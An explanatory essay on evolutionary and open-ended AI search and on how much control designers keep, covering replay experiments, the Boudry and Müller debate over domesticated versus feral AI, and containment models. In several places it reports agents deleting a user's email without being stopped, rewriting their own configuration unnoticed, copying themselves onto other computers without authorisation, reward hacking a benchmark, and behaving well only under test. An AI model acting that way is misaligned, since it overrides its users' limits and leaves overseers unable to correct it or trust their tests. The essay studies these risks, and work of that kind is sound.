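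According to the October paper, Jacob Beck and colleagues argue for a simpler approach in which designers drop the archive and repeatedly sample changes to the best verified solution. This keeps inheritance, but each new attempt starts from a single parent. The approach may work well when a language model can make large, informed changes, but it would discard any stepping stone that scored below the current best.

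## How much control does a designer keep?

Breeding only from the best verified program makes a search simpler, but the designer still can't predict what the next program will look like. Predicting a result is a different kind of control from directing a search towards it, or from being able to stop the search or discard its products.

A designer may be able to direct evolution, predict its results, or stop or undo it, and can have any one of these abilities without the other two. Doctors can predict that heavy use of an antibiotic will produce resistant bacteria, but they don't want those bacteria and can't remove them. A gardener who breeds a hardier plant and gives away the seeds has directed its evolution, but can't predict where it will spread or remove it afterwards. Ray could stop Tierra by switching off the computer, but he did not design its parasites and could not have predicted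 which would appear next.

Nearly all the searches described so far also ran on machines that their designers could switch off, so it was safe for the designers to learn about a loophole by letting a population find it.

### Replaying evolution

Gould suggested testing how predictable evolution is by "replaying life's tape" from some point in the past. He expected a replay to produce very different organisms, but thought that nobody could do the experiment. Researchers can do it on a small scale with bacteria and digital organisms.

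Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, take their method from an experiment by Travisano and colleagues on the bacterium *E. coli*. Twelve populations evolved separately on one sugar for 2,000 generations. Three bacteria from each then founded new populations, which evolved on a different sugar for 1,000 generations. This design separates three influences on a trait:

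- Adaptation is the change in the average across all the new populations.
- Chance is the variation among populations with the same founder.
- History is the variation between groups with different founders.

Suppose two founders have scores of 10 and 14, and each founds three populations. The first founder's descendants end at 29, 30 and 31, and the second's at 33, 34 and 35. Adaptation is 20 points, because the average rose from 12 to 32. Chance accounts for the one-point differences within each group. History accounts for the four-point gap between the groups, which is the same as the gap between the founders. Adaptation is a change in an average, while chance and history are measured as spread, so the three figures are not shares of a total.

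Wagenaar and Adami, in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), applied this approach to digital organisms that had adapted to one environment and were then moved to another. The organisms adapted quickly, but their history still affected their fitness. Adaptation mattered most when the two environments were dissimilar. When they were more similar, adaptation was slower and history mattered more.

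Bundy and colleagues later ran a much larger version in Avida. Ten populations evolved from the same ancestor in an environment that rewarded 38 logic functions. The researchers took the most common program from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 time units. Each of these 30 programs then founded ten populations in each of two new environments, and the resulting 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 time units.

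| | Overlapping environment | Orthogonal environment |
|---|---|---|
| Functions rewarded | The 38 old ones and 38 new ones | Only the 38 new ones |
| Fitness after a short history | Adaptation several times as large as history | Adaptation larger than history |
| Fitness after the longest history | History as large as adaptation, or slightly larger | Adaptation still larger than history |
| Genome length | Mostly chance and history | Mostly chance and history |

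The results for fitness and genome length differed because selection acted strongly only on fitness. It pushed every population towards higher fitness, whatever its starting point, but hardly acted on genome length, so nothing made the populations' lengths converge again once they had drifted apart. The old environment still affected fitness where its rewards overlapped with those of the new one, because programs kept earning rewards for what they could already do. In the orthogonal environment those abilities earned nothing, and within a few thousand time units adaptation had a larger effect on fitness than even the longest history.

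A designer can therefore predict the direction of the score more easily than anything the score leaves out. But even the score is only partly predictable. The ten original populations all improved under identical conditions, but they reached very different levels of fitness, and the gaps between them widened over time. Chance and ancestry decide the traits that selection ignores, and these tend to include traits that matter for safety, such as whether a robot damages its surroundings.

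These experiments measured average fitness and genome length, not behaviour, and the list of rewards stayed fixed during each run. They did not measure how predictable an open-ended search would be, where new organisms change what counts as success.

### Do creativity and control conflict?

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that creativity and control are in tension. They ask readers to imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share every result, so they might publish a new way to make biological weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what each scientist works on and who may know about it, and the society might never develop the technology.

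The argument depends on nobody being able to recognise either the useful ideas or the dangerous ones early. A designer who could spot the useful ideas would not need to give the search so much freedom, and one who could spot the dangerous ideas could exclude them and leave the rest alone. The skull image evolved on Picbreeder supports the assumption about useful ideas, since its ancestors included a crescent and a dish. The assumption about dangerous ideas is less certain. It may be hard to foresee every harmful invention, but a designer can often block a whole class of harm by limiting what candidates can affect.

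Restrictions don't always make a search less creative. Novelty search did much worse on the hard maze without its outer walls, and evolution stagnated when the minimal criterion was fully relaxed. Restrictions probably start to reduce creativity only once a search has enough of them to keep it out of unproductive regions.

Ecoffet and colleagues present the conflict as an open question and offer evidence on both sides. People bred wolves into dogs, and later bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. Unlike the people who released the toads, the fox breeders chose the parents of every generation.

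Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether a designer should always want agents to share the incentives that produced them. They credit nearly everything of moral worth to humans' departure from evolution's incentives. Reason evolved because it helped humans survive and reproduce, but people can also use it to pursue justice or art. This example also shows how weakly an incentive can steer behaviour. A designer who had set up evolution purely to maximise reproduction would regard birth control as a failure. People approve of where human reasoning led because they did the reasoning, and agents from another search might depart from their incentives in a direction that nobody welcomes.

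Several of the experiments they propose would measure control directly:

- Run an open-ended search for a while, make several copies of it, and continue each with different random numbers to see how far the copies diverge.
- Vary the selection pressures and the environment widely, looking for settings that reliably change the general character of the results.
- Train a controller that receives an exact statement of the intended objective and chooses the explicit incentives. This would show whether anyone can steer the search, leaving aside the difficulty of stating what one wants.
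- Fill chosen cells of a MAP-Elites grid with good candidates without ever producing a good candidate for certain forbidden cells.

Bundy and colleagues' experiment resembles the first of these, although they were studying biology and their environments were not open-ended.

The last experiment is difficult because a program usually has to test a candidate to determine what it does. In a simpler version, novelty search must find as many ways of moving as possible without ever running a robot that hits a wall. Suppose 10% of candidates would crash, and a screening program catches 99% of those before they run. A search with 250,000 candidates would still produce 250 crashes, which would be harmless in a simulation but not with a real robot in an office.

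### Safety tests that go out of date

Hughes and colleagues argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) uses that paper's definition of open-endedness to argue that such systems are inherently unpredictable, because their later products keep getting harder to predict for anyone who stops learning. A safety test passed by one product may therefore be weak evidence that later products are safe.

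The first part of this follows from the definition, but the conclusion about safety needs more support. A product can be impossible to predict in detail and still be harmless. For example, nobody could have written down Digital Red Queen's next champion in advance, but it could only disable other programs inside a simulated memory. The definition also requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting, so designers who keep studying a system might keep up with it if they learn fast enough.

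Sheth and colleagues also describe a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its community registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. The example shows that growth can outpace safety work, but not that it must. A designer who finds a more efficient way to detect harmful candidates could make a search safer without slowing it down. The trade-off holds only after the designer has made all such improvements.

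Two other OpenClaw incidents separate the kinds of control more clearly, although neither involved a population or selection. In one, the agent had been instructed to ask before acting, but the software dropped that rule when it shortened the agent's working memory. The agent began deleting a user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely. This shows that someone can direct an agent and still be unable to stop it. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This shows that being able to stop an agent is of little use until someone knows there is a reason to.

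One proposal is to let the overseers evolve alongside the system they watch. This could keep safety tests up to date, but it would also expose them to cycling, mediocre stability and the other failures of coevolution. Simpler proposals include limiting how far each new product may differ from the last, or having lightweight monitors check everything and pass doubtful cases to more resource-intensive ones.

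Sheth and colleagues also consider whether cooperation might emerge without any of these controls, and caution that coordination in a controlled setting may not last in an open one. In Tierra, for example, cooperation among programs made cheating possible.

### Does selection favour selfish AI?

In a 2023 paper, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich set out this argument in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the differences. On this argument, AI systems in a competitive market meet these conditions because companies make many versions, some succeed, and developers copy features of the successful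 ones into later versions.

Hendrycks observes that natural selection usually produces selfish organisms. Altruism evolves in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or when others return the favour. Hendrycks doesn't expect those circumstances to hold for AI systems far more capable than people, so he expects the most ruthless systems to spread.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that AI must therefore become selfish. The conditions can be met regardless of who or what does the selecting. Dogs vary, inherit their differences and reproduce unequally, yet people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient, and often kill those that attack humans. The tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents. Boudry and Friederich therefore distinguish domesticated populations, whose reproduction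 people control, from feral ones, which have regained control of their own.

This is a good objection to Hendrycks's inference, but, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, it doesn't establish that domesticated AI is safe. An army could breed AI systems to kill, as people have bred dogs to fight. They claim that the result then depends on what the breeders want.

The designer's control may also depend on what the breeders can detect. One objection to Boudry and Friederich is that an intelligent system might pretend to be docile to survive selection. They answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the objection assumes its conclusion. Ofria's digital organisms show that this answer is incomplete, because they evolved to behave differently in the test without having any intentions.

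However, Ofria's organisms could still produce more offspring outside the test by copying faster. If a person decides whether each copy of a system is made, the system has no other way to reproduce. It might still exploit the score, but selection would not favour escaping from the breeder.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on "evolvable AI", their term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and human control erodes. One of their examples of an ecosystem scenario is Ray's Tierra, although its programs could not leave their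 simulated world.

The distinction between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios is close to the one between domesticated and feral populations. But Müller and colleagues are much less reassured by the breeder scenario, because they argue that even careful breeding could weaken the designer's control and eventually lead to an ecosystem.

### Selecting for ability

Müller and colleagues argue that farmers could keep control of their animals because they selected for traits unrelated to control (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, does not make them better at escaping. Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape.

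This argument holds only if the most capable systems are less controllable than average and their offspring inherit some of that difference. Suppose a developer selects parents for ability, and these parents are on average 2 points less controllable than the population average. If offspring inherit half of that difference, the breeder's equation predicts that controllability will fall by 1 point per generation, even though nobody selected against it.

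In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Developers have selected these programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass the best human players without becoming harder to control, so ability and controllability don't have to conflict. But a chess program can only choose moves, so getting better at chess gives it no new ways to avoid control. A coding agent might gain such ways as it gets better at finding flaws in software.

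A breeder can also select for controllability directly, as the fox breeders selected for tameness. Boudry points out that companies already do something similar, because customers want obedient systems and developers retrain those that behave badly. Such selection can offset the loss of control if developers can measure controllability well enough.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, which may not reveal rare, catastrophic failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 failures in ten million uses. This estimate assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which was not true of Ofria's organisms.

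Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders selected dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but a dog that passes every test and then turns violent can harm only the people near it. Dog breeding is therefore a poor precedent for a system in which one rare failure could affect millions of people, which is the kind of failure Müller and colleagues had in mind.

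The two sides also disagree about whether current AI systems deceive people. Boudry believes that language models only appear to, because they continue stories in which deception makes sense and have nothing to gain from it. Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. For control, the cause matters less than the effect, because a system that behaves well only when someone is testing it makes the test unreliable.

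### Does imperfect containment select for escape?

Müller and colleagues also argue that imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for ways around it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They therefore want centralized human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete".

A simple model supports the claim about selection but not the need for perfection. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading on their own. In each round, a clean-up tool deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the copies of a rare variant, and every survivor then doubles. The ordinary copies fall to 20,000, then 400, then 8, then none. A single copy of the variant leaves an average of one descendant per round, so without further mutations its line will eventually die out by chance. The tool therefore eliminates the whole population, even though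 the variant is 50 times as likely as an ordinary copy to survive each round.

If each survivor becomes ten copies instead of two, then in each round the variant multiplies fivefold while the number of ordinary copies falls to a tenth. After four rounds there are 625 copies of the variant and 100 ordinary copies, so the tool has failed. Control can therefore be imperfect as long as no variant that arises can replace its losses.

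This standard is hard to meet because new variants may keep arising and the designer can't test the tool on all of them. Boudry notes that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. This record shows that imperfect containment can be enough but rarely is.

The same kind of selection can happen inside a breeder's own search. When Vesper screens out programs that exploit the score, the only exploiting programs that can reproduce are those its reviewer misses. Their high scores give them an advantage, so they don't need to escape to spread. This selection makes the search harder for the breeder to direct, but the breeder can still shut it down.

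### What if there are many breeders?

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralized control. Anyone can copy and modify a model once its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement, and criminals may select for the ability to attack. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal breeding.

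Boudry replies that having many breeders is different from having none. Medieval farmers created crop varieties through many separate decisions, without a central plan. If breeders want different things, AI systems may also be less likely to all evolve in the same direction. If people breed AI systems to be addictive or dangerous, Boudry blames their intentions rather than blind evolution.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of control. Each breeder can direct the systems they modify, but once thousands of people have copies, no one can stop or recall every copy. A company that publishes a model's weights and later discovers a dangerous trait can fix its next version, but it can't delete the earlier one from other people's computers.

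Selection for engagement is also harder to classify than Boudry suggests. Users who return to a chatbot because they find it hard to stop are not trying to breed an addictive chatbot. Boudry and Friederich mention what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed simply by favouring certain animals. The users' choices would fit this category, which lies between deliberate breeding and blind selection.

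### The Darwin Gödel Machine as a test case

The two sides apply their distinction differently to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues consider it one of several techniques bringing AI closer to an ecosystem, because it explores without a fixed end point and improves its own ability to write code. Boudry considers it a clear case of breeding. Its designers chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce, and no agent copies itself outside the experiment.

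In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) consider the distinction useful but too vague for regulators. They propose checking a system for five properties to find out whether it contains a working evolutionary loop. They do not apply the checklist to the Darwin Gödel Machine, but its designers have reported enough for a rough attempt.

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine |
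|---|---|
| Makes new copies autonomously | Partly: a fixed program decides which agents reproduce and when |
| Passes on changes | Yes: offspring inherit their parent's code |
| Produces variation | Yes: agents edit copies of their own code |
| Is under selection | Yes: mainly through benchmarks that people chose |
| Can act on its surroundings | Partly: agents edit and run code to complete the benchmark tasks |

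The machine has most of an evolutionary loop, yet it fits the definition of a breeder scenario. The checklist alone therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because under it a benchmark that people chose and survival in the wild are the same kind of property. Control depends more on who decides when an agent reproduces, and on whether it can reproduce on computers that its designers don't run. The published experiments support Boudry on both points.

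The designers' control was still incomplete. They could end the search at any time, but they could not have listed the features the agents would add. Although they could direct the search towards higher benchmark scores, one agent raised its measured result by reward hacking. The system is correctly called domesticated, but that is little evidence that it does what its designers intended.

Müller and colleagues have a stronger case about the direction of research. Hyperagents may also rewrite the procedure for proposing changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) goes further, describing a Red Queen Gödel Machine whose evaluation evolves alongside the agent. *The Red Queen hypothesis* argues that a fixed test limits how good an agent can become, because the agent stops improving once it has learned everything the test can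 measure. If evaluations like this become common, Boudry will no longer be able to point to a benchmark that people fixed in advance. People would still have designed the process that changes the evaluation, and could still turn it off.

### What would happen after an escape?

An ecosystem scenario would require AI systems to reproduce outside their designers' control. Müller and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution. Evolution also requires the copies to differ in heritable ways that affect how many further copies they make. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce without any source of mutations.

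Language-model agents could supply the missing variation by rewriting their own code. This weakens one of Boudry's reassurances, that selfish drives would take thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection to evolve. That estimate suits small random mutations, but a language model can make larger and better-informed changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine made large gains in coding in only 80 rounds. Better coding is not a selfish drive, but this speed suggests that biological timescales are a poor guide to how fast such agents could evolve.

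Boudry and Friederich could answer that AI systems planning their own changes don't evolve blindly, so the usual argument that evolution produces selfishness doesn't apply to them. That may be true, but it offers people little protection, because evolution directed by an AI system is no more under human control than blind evolution.

Systems that people had bred to be docile might stay docile for a while. The replay experiments suggest that this would depend on the new environment. The systems' history could remain as important as new adaptation if that environment still rewarded much of what developers had selected for, but adaptation could soon outweigh even a long history if it rewarded entirely different abilities. Wagenaar and Adami also found that populations quickly lost computing abilities after moving to a new environment, whether or not it resembled the old one. Docility in an AI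 system is very different from a logic function in Avida, so these findings are only a reason not to assume that docility would last.

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral, through an accident or a deliberate release, and would be very hard to eliminate. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones. He argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and that arms races rarely end in permanent victory. Müller and colleagues expect a worse outcome, because a self-copying system would compete with people for resources that both need.

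They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that this principle ignores the benefits lost by giving up a useful technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Yet Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh suggest rules that would help enforce such a ban. The rules would prevent agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, require every variant to carry a signature that its developer could revoke, and require developers to show in advance that they could shut the system down.
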